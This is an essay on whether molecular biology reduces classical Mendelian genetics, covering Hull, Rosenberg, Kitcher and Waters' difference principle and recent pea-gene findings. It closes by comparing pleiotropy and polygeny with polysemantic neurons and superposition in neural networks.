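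If features and circuits are to be the reducing theory, the laws to be reduced would have to come from the level that Simon and colleagues call psychology. These laws would have to state what a given kind of network does with a given kind of input, and hold for networks that nobody has yet examined. Mendel had a quantitative law of this sort before anyone knew the mechanism behind it. Simon and colleagues list none for model behavior, and they warn that most large-scale measurements of networks obey no simple law, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Interpretability may instead turn out to resemble genetics as Kitcher describes it, with patching and ablation as patterns of reasoning that researchers reuse from one model to the next. Its successes would then be explanations of particular behaviors, like Kimbrough's token-token reductions, and there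 would be no laws for Nagel's conditions to apply to.

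## Why genes and traits do not match one to one

Nagel's connectability condition requires a bridge law for each classical term that molecular biology lacks, such as "gene", "allele" or "dominant". In *Reduction in Genetics—Biology or Philosophy?* (1972), Hull argued that many empirical and conceptual difficulties stand in the way of any systematic inference between the two theories. The difficulty later writers took up most often is the many–many relation between Mendelian terms and molecular mechanisms, in which one term covers several mechanisms and one kind of mechanism falls under several terms. In *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won’t Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990), Waters observes that philosophers had come to treat genetics as a paradigm of nonreduction and to cite it in debates about social science and everyday psychology.

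### Several mechanisms of dominance

Breeding experiments alone can establish that one allele is dominant over another. But *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) explains that the molecular mechanism of dominance differs from case to case.

In Mendel's peas, one working copy of the gene is enough to keep the seed round, which is typical. For some other genes, half the usual amount of protein is below a critical threshold, so the hybrid shows the effect of the broken allele, and the broken allele is dominant. An allele can also be dominant because it does something extra. For example, an oncogene, a gene that promotes cancer, may be active in cells where its normal counterpart is inactive, and also having a normal copy does not prevent the harm.

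A dominant allele may do its normal job, do nothing or do too much. Conversely, alleles that yield no working protein seem to form a single molecular kind, yet they are recessive at some loci and dominant at others. The difference depends on how much of the protein the organism needs, which the allele's own sequence does not determine.

Some geneticists have proposed replacing the distinction between dominant and recessive with one between gain and loss of function. Sterelny and Griffiths point out that the two distinctions do not match, because some losses of function are dominant. It can also be unclear whether a mutation is a gain or a loss. An oncogene seems to have gained a function, but if its proper function was to stay inactive in certain cells, its control system has lost a function.

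Schaffner's 1993 definition of dominance shows how hard it is to state the bridge law. Suppose allele *a* has DNA sequence α and allele *b* has sequence β. Then *a* is dominant over *b* if and only if two copies of α produce protein P, two copies of β produce protein Q, and one copy of each produces P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this describes how one instance of dominance could come about, whereas a reduction has to cover the concept. Schaffner had already answered this kind of objection in 1976, arguing that specifying one molecular situation is enough because the higher-level situation follows from it. That answer works well for explaining why a particular pea is round, but a law of inheritance covers every species that reproduces sexually.

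Letting α, β, P and Q stand for any sequences and proteins would not help either. When a broken allele is dominant, hybrids make half the normal amount of the protein and individuals with two broken copies make none. The two genotypes have the same trait without producing the same protein, so the definition would wrongly exclude such cases.

Hull concluded that the molecular counterpart of a dominant gene could only be "a highly specified molecular mechanism, not an isolated stretch of DNA". Sterelny and Griffiths object that bridge laws identifying genes in this way would have to describe unmanageably large parts of the cell, and that many combinations of sequence and surroundings would still count as the same allele. They also object that the proposal fits badly with how geneticists talk. Geneticists have known since the 1920s about position effects, in which a gene's influence on a trait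 changes when the gene moves to a new place on a chromosome. They describe this as the same gene in new surroundings, which makes sense only if the surroundings are not part of the gene.

Nagel and Schaffner would count the surroundings among the initial conditions of the derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the derivation then works only if its premises cover everything that affects the outcome, including parts of the organism's environment. If organisms consist only of molecules, a complete description exists for every case, but nobody has written one and perhaps nobody ever will.

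### The gene for red eyes

Rosenberg reached a similar conclusion in 1985 with a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most rigorous version of the objection. Classical geneticists identify a gene by its effect on the phenotype, so a molecular account of "the gene for red eyes" has to connect DNA with red eyes. But the production of red pigment begins at many molecular genes and follows branching pathways, some of which duplicate or depend on one another. A reductionist could describe the gene by the steps of these pathways or by the stretches of DNA where they begin, but Rosenberg judged that either description would be "too intricate to be of any practical explanatory upshot".

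Waters replies to this argument that classical explanations needed only a difference in one gene that causes a difference in a trait. The argument is persuasive if "the gene for red eyes" means everything a fly needs to make red pigment, but Morgan's school meant something narrower.

How closely genes match traits also depends on which traits one considers. Rosenberg (1997) notes in *Reductionism Redux* that Mendel's regularities have far fewer exceptions when the traits are molecular, because at that level there seems to be one trait for each gene. Whether a pea has a working starch-branching enzyme depends fairly directly on one gene, while the shape of the seed also depends on sugar, water and drying. Even at the molecular level the match is imperfect, since cells can splice the RNA from one gene in different ways and make several proteins from it. But much of the complexity arises between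 the protein and the visible trait.

### Polygeny and pleiotropy in numbers

Many genes can influence one trait, which is called polygeny, and one gene can influence many traits, which is called pleiotropy. Geneticists now measure both with genome-wide association studies. In these studies, researchers examine the DNA of many people at places where individuals commonly differ by a single nucleotide. For each place, they test whether some trait differs on average between people with one version and people with the other.

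Human height is a well-studied example of polygeny. According to the review *Genetic Variability in Child Growth Among South American Populations* (2025), one of the earliest studies found a variant that explained 0.3 percent of the variation in height, and a later study of 183,727 people found 180 places in the genome linked to height. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants. They lie in 7,209 segments that average about 90,000 nucleotides in length and together cover about 21 percent of the genome.

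Together, these variants account for 40 percent of the variation in height in populations of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20 percent in other populations. The relevant regions and the sizes of their effects are similar across ancestries. The gap probably exists because some variants are more common in one population than another, and because populations differ in which neighboring variants people tend to inherit together.

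Some traits appear to be influenced by more variants than height is. *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci* (2025) used a statistical model to estimate that about 12,600 variants influence height, close to the number already found, and that about 16,200 influence neuroticism, a personality trait.

Pleiotropy is common too. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) combined 100,526 association studies and found that 64 percent of the genes they implicated were associated with traits across multiple diseases. *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes* (2026) puts the figure at nearly half for genes in the standard catalog of such studies.

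The number of traits a typical variant is found to affect depends on how many traits researchers measure and how finely they divide them. *Genome-wide characterization of circulating metabolic biomarkers* (2024) measured 233 blood traits and found 276 regions of the genome associated with at least one of them. Of these, 86 were associated with only one trait, but the region around the gene *APOE* was associated with 214. Most of the 233 traits were measures of fats and the particles that carry them, so a single effect on fat transport could be counted many times.

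Overlap between similar traits only partly explains why one genetic region can be associated with several traits. *Genetic architecture of plasma metabolome in 254,825 individuals* (2025) reports that 323 of 427 regions were associated with more than one trait, and 286 of those with traits in different chemical categories.

A variant associated with two traits may affect only one of them, because a neighboring variant that people usually inherit with it might affect the other. *Genome-Wide Assessment of Pleiotropy Across >1000 Traits from Global Biobanks* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how much apparent pleiotropy arises this way. Real pleiotropy also seems to have some order. Under the universal model, every gene can be expected to affect every trait, while under the modular model, genes with similar functions affect groups of related traits. According to *Functional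 Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (2025), recent studies favor the modular model.

Hull's objection is about the relation between the terms of two theories, which these figures on genes and traits do not measure. Classical genetics already accounted for both polygeny and pleiotropy, so their existence alone cannot show that the classical theory fails to connect with the molecular one. The figures do lend weight to Rosenberg's version of the objection, in which a gene is identified by its effect on a trait. A molecular definition of "the genes for height" would then need thousands of entries covering a fifth of the genome, and would still leave more than half the variation in height unexplained.

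### Kitcher's search for a molecular definition of "gene"

Kitcher's argument against bridge laws concerns the word "gene" rather than traits. Geneticists have defined the word in many ways, and *Genes* (Kitcher, 1982) opens with 16 definitions compiled by Elof Carlson, ranging from "an undefined unit" to a stretch of nucleic acid that specifies a product. Kitcher did not think that such changes cut a term off from later science. Chemists referred to acids long before they could describe them as compounds that furnish hydrogen ions, and they learned more about the same substances from the later description. Molecular biology might have supplied a similar description of genes.

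In the 1984 paper, Kitcher argued that it had not and could not. The bridge law would have to take this form:

x is a gene if and only if M(x),

where M is a description in molecular terms. Setting aside viruses whose genes are made of RNA, the task is to say which stretches of DNA are genes.

Length will not do, because genes come in many lengths and for any given length there are stretches of DNA that are not genes.

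A more promising definition of a gene is whatever lies between a signal to start transcription and the next signal to stop, but this doesn't always match how geneticists count. One mutation could put a stop signal in the middle of a gene, and a second could put a new start signal after it. The cell would then make two useless products from that stretch. Geneticists would still count it as one allele because it descends from one gene, but under this definition it would be two.

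Kitcher's more important objection to this criterion is that cells do not transcribe every gene, such as the operator in the *lac* operon. Many biologists would now call the operator a regulatory region and reserve "gene" for a stretch of DNA with a product, so the example may look dated. Pod color in peas is a better one. Green and yellow pods behave in crosses as the effects of two alleles, although the stretch that codes for the protein is the same in both. Orgogozo (2016) distinguishes the "Mendelian gene", a unit of inheritance that researchers detect through differences in phenotype, from the "molecular gene", a stretch of DNA that the cell transcribes into something useful. Their boundaries do not always match. If a reductionist defined "gene" by its product, Mendel's laws would also hold for differences that the definition left out.

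The reductionist might then resort to brute force. There are only finitely many organisms on Earth, past, present and future, and so finitely many genes. In principle someone could describe the structure of every one and join the descriptions:

x is a gene if and only if M₁(x) or M₂(x) or … or Mₙ(x).

With this disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or", and a lot of work, the reductionist might show that every actual gene obeys some law of transmission. Kitcher replies that a law must also cover genes that could have existed but never did. For example, a fly might have been born with a mutation that no fly ever has, and the law should cover how that allele would have been passed on. The list does not include that allele, and adding more entries does not solve the problem because there are indefinitely many possible genes.

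A molecule's structure may not be enough to make it a gene. Kitcher imagines atoms coming together by chance in space to form a molecule with the same structure as the fruit fly's white-eye allele. If that molecule is not a fruit fly gene, then being a gene depends partly on history, and no list of structures could fully define what a gene is.

A reductionist could instead group the structures by what they do, but Sterelny and Griffiths argue that the bridge law would then explain nothing. In their view, all alleles have in common only that they affect the phenotype and sit on chromosomes in a way that makes their effects appear in Mendelian ratios. If biologists count a structure as an allele because it obeys Mendel's laws, they cannot then explain those laws by saying that alleles have such structures.

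The last option is to drop "if and only if" and use a one-way condition that every gene meets but other things may meet too. Kitcher objects that too many other things meet such conditions for them to support a law. But "a stretch of DNA in a chromosome" was good enough for the corrected second law, because that law concerns only where genes are and how chromosomes carry them. A law about dominance concerns what alleles do, and given Hull's examples, the reductionist lacks even a useful one-way condition for that.

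### Missing connections and unwieldy ones

The objection conflates two claims: that classical terms have no connection to molecular ones, and that any connection is too complex to explain anything. The first claim is almost certainly false. Kimbrough's token-token reduction connects the two theories case by case, and each instance of dominance is some molecular arrangement. Joining all the possible arrangements with "or" would produce a true bridge law, though perhaps an infinitely long one.

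Sterelny and Griffiths report that few philosophers think molecular genetics replaced classical genetics in the way that the oxygen theory of burning replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Replacement would be a natural conclusion if the two theories had no connection, but it is hard to reconcile with geneticists' continued use of crosses to find which stretch of DNA is responsible for a trait. In 1997 Rosenberg did say that molecular genetics replaces classical genetics in one respect, because no single kind of thing does what classical genes were supposed to do.

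The second claim is more serious. The philosopher Jerry Fodor worked out its logic for psychology and the social sciences. If a higher-level law is that all S are T, and S can be any of the molecular kinds M₁, M₂ and so on, while T can be any of N₁, N₂ and so on, then the molecular version is "whatever is M₁ or M₂ or … is N₁ or N₂ or …". This may be true, but it is a bundle of separate laws, such as that M₁ leads to N₃ and M₂ to N₁. Classical genetics has a single rule that two hybrids produce offspring with the dominant trait three times in four. A molecular version would need one clause for cases like wrinkled peas, another for proteins with a critical threshold and so on, and the list would not show why the ratio is the same each time.

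Rosenberg's argument from eye pigment supports only a modest form of this second claim. At the time, Rosenberg held that molecular genetics would in principle give the best explanations, but that classical genetics gave the best ones available to people, given their limits. Computers can ease these limits, and Rosenberg later changed sides, largely because they had become so much better at storing and processing information. Kitcher's argument does not depend on such limits, because even a computer that held the sequence of every gene that ever existed would have no rule for deciding whether a new stretch of DNA was a gene.

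## Waters' reply that gene differences cause trait differences

Rosenberg's argument about red eyes counts against reduction only if classical genetics had a simpler relation between genes and traits than molecular genetics has. Waters (1990, reprinted in Sober 2006, *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*) replied that it did not. By 1915 Morgan's group had listed 25 loci that affect eye color in fruit flies. Waters also quotes Alfred Sturtevant, one of Morgan's students, who discussed the red-eye example in his 1916 doctoral thesis.

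Sturtevant wrote that a single gene makes the difference between red and white eyes. But red is a complex color, and producing it takes at least five interacting genes and probably many more, with some on every chromosome. Eye color also depends indirectly on all the genes that keep the fly alive. Sturtevant concluded that one can "in no sense identify a given gene with the red color of the eye", and that the same holds for every trait.

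So the many–many relation was already part of the classical theory, and Waters argues that the branching pathways Rosenberg described explain it.

Not every early geneticist was as careful as Sturtevant. In *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, Radick traces talk of "genes for" traits to the heyday of Mendelian genetics. On Radick's account, Bateson's school treated genes as all-or-nothing units that fully determined an organism's characters. Waters' reply therefore works for Morgan's school but not for every self-described Mendelian. That is enough for the argument with Rosenberg, because the theory Schaffner hoped to reduce was Morgan's.

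### The difference principle

Rosenberg wanted a molecular account of what makes a fly's eyes red. According to Waters, classical geneticists explained why some flies in a population had red eyes while others had white ones, and did not try to explain what makes the eyes red. In 1994 Waters stated the idea behind such explanations as the difference principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, it holds that differences in a classical gene cause uniform differences in phenotype, in particular genetic and environmental contexts.

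Some notation makes it easier to see how little this requires. Suppose that a trait T depends on an organism's genotype at many loci, g₁ to gₙ, and on its environment e:

T = f(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, e).

A law about how genes produce the trait would have to describe the function f. To apply the difference principle, a geneticist holds everything except g₁ fixed at some values c and compares two genotypes at the first locus, u and v. Even if f is as complicated as Rosenberg says, the geneticist needs to know only that f(u, c) and f(v, c) differ, and that they differ in the same way in every individual that shares c.

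This is why the principle carries over to the molecular level when a law leading from genes to traits does not. If molecular biologists discover that u and v are the DNA sequences α and β, they can put the sequences into the classical explanation and leave the rest unchanged. They have to connect particular alleles to particular sequences, but they don't need a molecular definition of "the gene for red eyes" or a chemical description of f, which would have to include all the pathways that Rosenberg described.

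No two flies share exactly the same genes. Waters points out that a difference in one gene could still have a uniform effect in the flies Morgan's school studied, because they came from laboratory populations of close relatives whose other genes were similar enough. In molecular terms, the relevant parts of their DNA were alike.

If c had to include every other gene and every detail of the environment, the principle would be close to trivial, because two individuals alike in all respects but one can hardly differ for any other reason. The principle is informative because c can leave out much of this detail, and breeding experiments show how much can be left out.

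### Bridges' testcross

Calvin Bridges, another member of Morgan's group, crossed flies that differed in two traits. The recessive allele *pr* gives purple eyes, and the recessive allele *vg* gives vestigial wings, which are little more than stumps. Bridges took females that had inherited both normal alleles from one parent and both mutant alleles from the other, and mated them with males that had purple eyes and vestigial wings. In this kind of cross, called a testcross, the appearance of each offspring shows which alleles the hybrid parent passed on, as in Mendel's crosses back to plants with wrinkled green seeds.

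| Eyes | Wings | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Normal | 1,339 |
| Purple | Vestigial | 1,195 |
| Red | Vestigial | 151 |
| Purple | Normal | 154 |

Independent assortment would have produced about 710 offspring with each of the four combinations of traits, so about half would have had a new combination. Only 305 of the 2,839 offspring, or 10.7 percent, had one.

The classical explanation is that the two loci are on the same chromosome and that crossing over between them put a new combination of alleles into 10.7 percent of the eggs. Geneticists can use the same figure to predict that if the females had inherited *pr* from one parent and *vg* from the other, the common and rare classes would have swapped, and about one in ten offspring would have had either both mutant traits or neither.

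The explanation assumes two loci, two alleles at each, a dominance relation for each pair, and a rate of crossing over. A geneticist who believed that genes were made of protein, as many once did, would have explained the counts the same way. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, Morgan said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious. For their experiments, he said, it did not make "the slightest difference" whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

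The explanation uses the difference principle to get from alleles to traits, as in the Morgan group's simpler cross of red-eyed and purple-eyed flies. Bridges sorted almost 3,000 flies into four classes without tracking their other genes, so the genetic context could vary a good deal without undermining the result.

The two common classes of flies should have been about equal in number, but there were too few purple-eyed flies with vestigial wings for chance to explain the difference. Probably more of them than of the other class died before Bridges could count them. If so, these alleles affected survival as well as eyes and wings, as Sturtevant would have expected.

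### Finding the differences in DNA

Molecular biologists have since found many of the gene differences that classical geneticists inferred. One causes the difference between red and white eyes, which was Sturtevant's example. *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?*, a philosophical paper on laboratory practice, describes how Morgan and Bridges traced this difference to a locus on the X chromosome in the 1910s. In 1984 Gehring and colleagues put a working copy of the gene into flies whose own copies were defective, and the flies made the normal pigment. The added DNA was enough only because the flies already had everything else that the pigment requires.

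In 1990, the same year Waters' paper was published, researchers identified the insertion that makes Mendel's peas wrinkled. Waters cited this discovery as evidence that molecular biologists faced many obstacles in finding Mendelian genes, but that a conceptual gap was not one of them.

Nobody can sequence Mendel's own plants, so the evidence that they had this insertion is indirect. *Genetic Variation Controlling Wrinkled Seed Phenotypes in Pisum* reports a survey of a pea collection in which every line that was wrinkled because of the *r* locus carried the same insertion. Mutations at a second locus, *rb*, also wrinkle the seeds, but no one in Europe knew of them before the 1930s. The insertion is therefore by far the most likely cause of the wrinkling in Mendel's peas. It probably replaces the last 62 amino acids of the starch-branching enzyme with 30 different ones.

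The *rb* gene also shows why the principle has to mention a context. A difference at *r* can explain why some seeds are round and others wrinkled among plants that all have a working *rb* gene, and a difference at *rb* can explain the same contrast among plants that all have a working *r* gene. Both explanations can be correct, and neither gene is the only gene for round seeds.

A single gene difference can also have several effects, which is called pleiotropy. According to Sussmilch and colleagues, the insertion at *r* also accounts for the unusual shape of the starch grains, and Feng and colleagues found that the same locus is the main source of variation in seed protein content. Pleiotropy is compatible with the difference principle, which can be applied to each effect separately.

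By 2010 molecular biologists had identified the genes behind four of Mendel's seven traits. In a 2025 *Nature* article, Feng and colleagues confirmed those four and investigated the other three (pod color, pod shape and flower position). They also found a rare form of the white-flower allele in which a second change within the same gene had restored its function, which is very direct evidence that the difference in flower color lies in that gene.

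Pod shape depends on a stiff inner layer called parchment, and pods without it are constricted around the peas. A plant lacks parchment if it has two recessive alleles at either of two loci, *P* and *V*. Feng and colleagues found that the *p* allele has a premature stop signal in the gene for a small signalling molecule. In plants with the *v* allele, they found about 23,000 nucleotides of mobile DNA inserted next to the gene for a transcription factor that probably helps cell walls thicken. They consider this insertion a strong candidate cause but have not worked out how it acts.

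No one knows whether Mendel's plants differed at *P*, at *V*, or at *P* in some crosses and *V* in others. Mendel's explanation of the three-to-one ratio is the same for any cross in which the plants differed at just one locus, whichever locus it was.

For flower position, Feng and colleagues first compared the DNA of hundreds of pea lines, which pointed to a region of about 40 million nucleotides on chromosome 4. They then crossed plants and ruled out any stretch of DNA that crossing over separated from the bunched-flower trait. This left 1.33 million nucleotides containing 20 genes. Only one of these genes had a difference that consistently accompanied the trait. The difference was a deletion of five nucleotides, which disables a protein that probably helps regulate the growing tip of the stem.

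### Waters' molecular gene

None of these identifications needed a general definition of "gene", but Waters offered one. The 1990 version loosely defines a Mendelian gene as a relatively short segment of DNA that functions as a unit in influencing the cell's chemical reactions. This covers regulatory regions as well as stretches that code for proteins.

In 1994 Waters proposed a more precise concept of the gene for molecular biology. Under this concept, a gene is always a gene *for* the linear sequence of some product at some stage of its production. For example, cells often cut pieces out of an RNA molecule before they translate it. The whole stretch of DNA is then a gene for the original RNA, and the stretch without the parts that match the removed pieces is a gene for the chain of amino acids. Biologists who draw the boundaries of a gene in different places may therefore have different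 products in mind.

Yellow pods show that this concept and the difference principle can pick out different stretches of DNA. *ChlG* itself is intact in yellow-podded plants, so they have the same gene for the sequence of the chlorophyll enzyme as green-podded plants. Even the looser definition of 1990 fits awkwardly, because the neighboring DNA that yellow-podded plants lack has no known role in making pods green. The deletion leaves the remains of a neighboring gene beside *ChlG*, and the cell reads parts of both into a single useless RNA, which seems to be why the pods are yellow. Feng and colleagues predict that deleting the rest of the neighboring gene as well would turn the pods green again.

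The difference principle fits this case. Green-podded and yellow-podded plants differ at one place on a chromosome, and this difference passes from parent to offspring according to Mendel's rules and causes a uniform difference in pod color. Waters' reply to Rosenberg is therefore easier to defend than either definition that came with it.

### How far the reply goes

A person can know that the five-nucleotide deletion makes the difference between bunched and ordinary flowers without knowing how a pea plant places its flowers. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis about the signals involved is based largely on what is known about a related pathway in other plants. Leaving such questions open helped classical genetics advance, but it also means that Waters' reply doesn't refute Rosenberg's description of the pigment pathways and shows only that classical genetics never had to summarize them.

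The explanations also hold only within their context, and a geneticist may not know the limits of that context. In one of Feng and colleagues' crosses, 32 of 397 plants had the recessive genotype for bunched flowers but looked normal. They attribute this to a second locus, *Mfa*, whose recessive form hides the effect of the deletion. If the two loci assort independently, one in 16 plants, or about 25, should have both recessive genotypes, which is reasonably close to 32. The next generation also fit the model, although some of these plants still had slightly bunched flowers. Earlier geneticists had reported puzzling ratios for this trait, and *Mfa* may explain some of them.

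Once the description of the context includes *Mfa*, the difference principle applies again. Revising the context like this is a sensible way to do research, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a geneticist can respond to any exception by looking for another gene or an environmental factor. The geneticist then has to find the gene, which is a check on this practice. Feng and colleagues traced *Mfa* to a region on chromosome 6 but have not yet identified the gene.

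No one can hold fixed the thousands of other genes that affect a trait such as human height. Association studies find average differences between groups of people, not a uniform difference between individuals. Waters later generalized the principle into an account of causes that actually vary in a population.

### Whether this is still reduction

Waters did not claim to have met Nagel's formal conditions, which in Waters' view belonged to an outdated picture of theories as sets of statements. Waters thought philosophers had spent too long arguing about definitions, and asked instead whether genetics satisfied the "spirit" of Nagel's account, meaning whether molecular biology explains the success of classical genetics. Biochemists had found unexpected connections between crossing over, DNA copying and DNA repair. This is one sign that genetics does satisfy it, because Nagel considered surprising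 connections a mark of an important reduction. But Waters admitted to having no account of the reduction that these signs pointed to, and left it to philosophers to develop a new one.

Kitcher (1999), in *The Hegemony of Molecular Biology*, objects that this is not enough to derive general laws. He compares two statements from classical genetics. The first is that people with two copies of the sickle-cell allele become ill when oxygen is low, and here he grants the reductionist a partial success. The allele's sequence leads to an altered hemoglobin, which clumps together when oxygen is scarce and bends red blood cells into rigid crescents that block small vessels. A biologist needs only the sequences of the normal and mutant alleles to begin this derivation.

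The second statement is the corrected law of independent assortment. Kitcher still thinks that deriving it requires a structural description of all genes, because the principles of chemistry apply to molecules based on their structure. A description of what genes do, such as serving as templates for proteins, doesn't help, and Kitcher says Waters' 1994 paper has this problem. Such a description also omits genes that no longer make a product because they have lost their regulatory regions.

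Waters had anticipated part of this in a footnote to the 1990 paper, where he pointed out that a one-way condition that every gene meets would be enough. Such a condition is enough for the corrected second law.

The basic theory of molecular genetics is not enough to derive the difference principle, that gene differences cause trait differences, because it has no general rule leading from proteins to traits. The most anyone could derive from it is that some differences in DNA make a difference to some traits in some contexts. Molecular biologists therefore explain instances of the principle one at a time, as they did for wrinkled peas and white-eyed flies. These explanations amount to a good deal of explanatory reduction, but Nagel's account requires deriving the principle itself from the molecular theory.

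Another critic, Vance (1996), rejects the question of whether molecular genetics is reducing classical genetics. In *Heroic Antireductionism and Genetics*, Vance argues that reductionists must wrongly assume that molecular genetics is independent of classical genetics, and that many antireductionists have needlessly accepted this assumption. Vance thinks there is a single science of genetics, which still relies on breeding experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar view in Waters' later work, in which geneticists kept the classical ways of reasoning and investigating, recast them in molecular terms and added new techniques.

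*Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* accepts much of this but argues that reductions also occur in laboratory work. For classical geneticists, a gene's position was a band on a chromosome, which corresponds to a very long stretch of DNA with no exact boundaries. Molecular geneticists kept using these bands for decades to narrow down where to look for a gene. Once they had molecular markers, identifiable bits of DNA that vary between individuals, they no longer needed the bands. The paper calls this a "practical reduction" because researchers can now reach the same goal without the older concept.

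The search for the flower-position gene supports both views. Feng and colleagues located it by markers and nucleotide numbers, without needing bands. But to narrow the search from 40 million nucleotides to 1.33 million, they still had to cross plants and find offspring whose chromosomes had exchanged pieces, as Bridges did with flies.

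## Whether network parts match behaviors one to one

Rosenberg's argument about red eyes has a close counterpart in neural networks. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, much as a pleiotropic gene affects several traits. A well-known example in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Conversely, many neurons can jointly represent one concept or remembered fact, as thousands of genetic variants jointly influence height. If both patterns are common, the phrase "the neuron for cars" is as misleading as "the gene for red eyes".

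### Superposition

For several years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small networks can learn superposition when features are rare in the training data. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

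A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A toy case with two neurons and three features shows how the extra features fit in and what they cost. Let the three directions be 120 degrees apart:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **d**₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are **d**₁ and the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. Replacing negative values with zero leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the activations are **d**₁ + **d**₂, and the same procedure gives ½, ½ and 0, so each feature appears at half its true strength. This error is called interference, and it does little harm as long as the features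 seldom occur together.

The first neuron in this example takes part in all three features, and the second and third features each use both neurons. Superposition would therefore produce the counterparts of both pleiotropy and polygeny. The mixtures would also be arbitrary, because the network could have assigned features to directions in many other ways that work equally well. Researchers have usually responded by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these features are not a unique decomposition of what the network does.

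### Evidence that most neurons have one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find that evidence. The original example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. On reexamination, no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars also looks less arbitrary now, because Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

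An experiment on the network's design provides stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the new last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, this change should not have helped, since it added no neurons. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had one for each kind.

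Cammarata cites preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". According to these audits, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found in 2023 that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

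The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fires when the next word will be "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its training history explains how these are connected, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two jobs. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they count the traits that a gene affects. Cammarata advises against treating the figure as precise.

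In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on judgments about which texts belong together. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group its activations by the role it plays. In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. They also tested whether short written descriptions of neurons could predict their behavior. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they removed a neuron's activity and substituted activations simulated from its description. In the neuron's strongest range, the simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the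 damage from the removal that a substitute could repair.

Each neuron in a language model has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what concepts these outputs represent, and tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it across most layers.

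This result is compatible with a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. The neuron is polysemantic in its inputs, but its output does one thing. Similarly, the gene for the starch-branching enzyme in peas has one product but affects the seed's shape, starch grains and protein content. Networks would then offer a parallel to Rosenberg's remark that there seems to be about one trait for each gene at the molecular level, since neurons match their immediate outputs much more closely than they match the behaviors to which those outputs contribute.

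Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

### Many neurons for each behavior

If Cammarata's estimate is right and holds for every large model, we could say what most neurons do, but a behavior could still depend on many neurons, even if each neuron had only one function. In the same way, ten thousand genes could affect height even if every gene in the genome affected exactly one trait.

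Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. This is more encouraging than Rosenberg's account of eye pigment, in which the pathways are too intricate for the explanation to succeed, but a fact still usually depends on many neurons, as a polygenic trait depends on many genes.

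*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the parts of the model they tested, which raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

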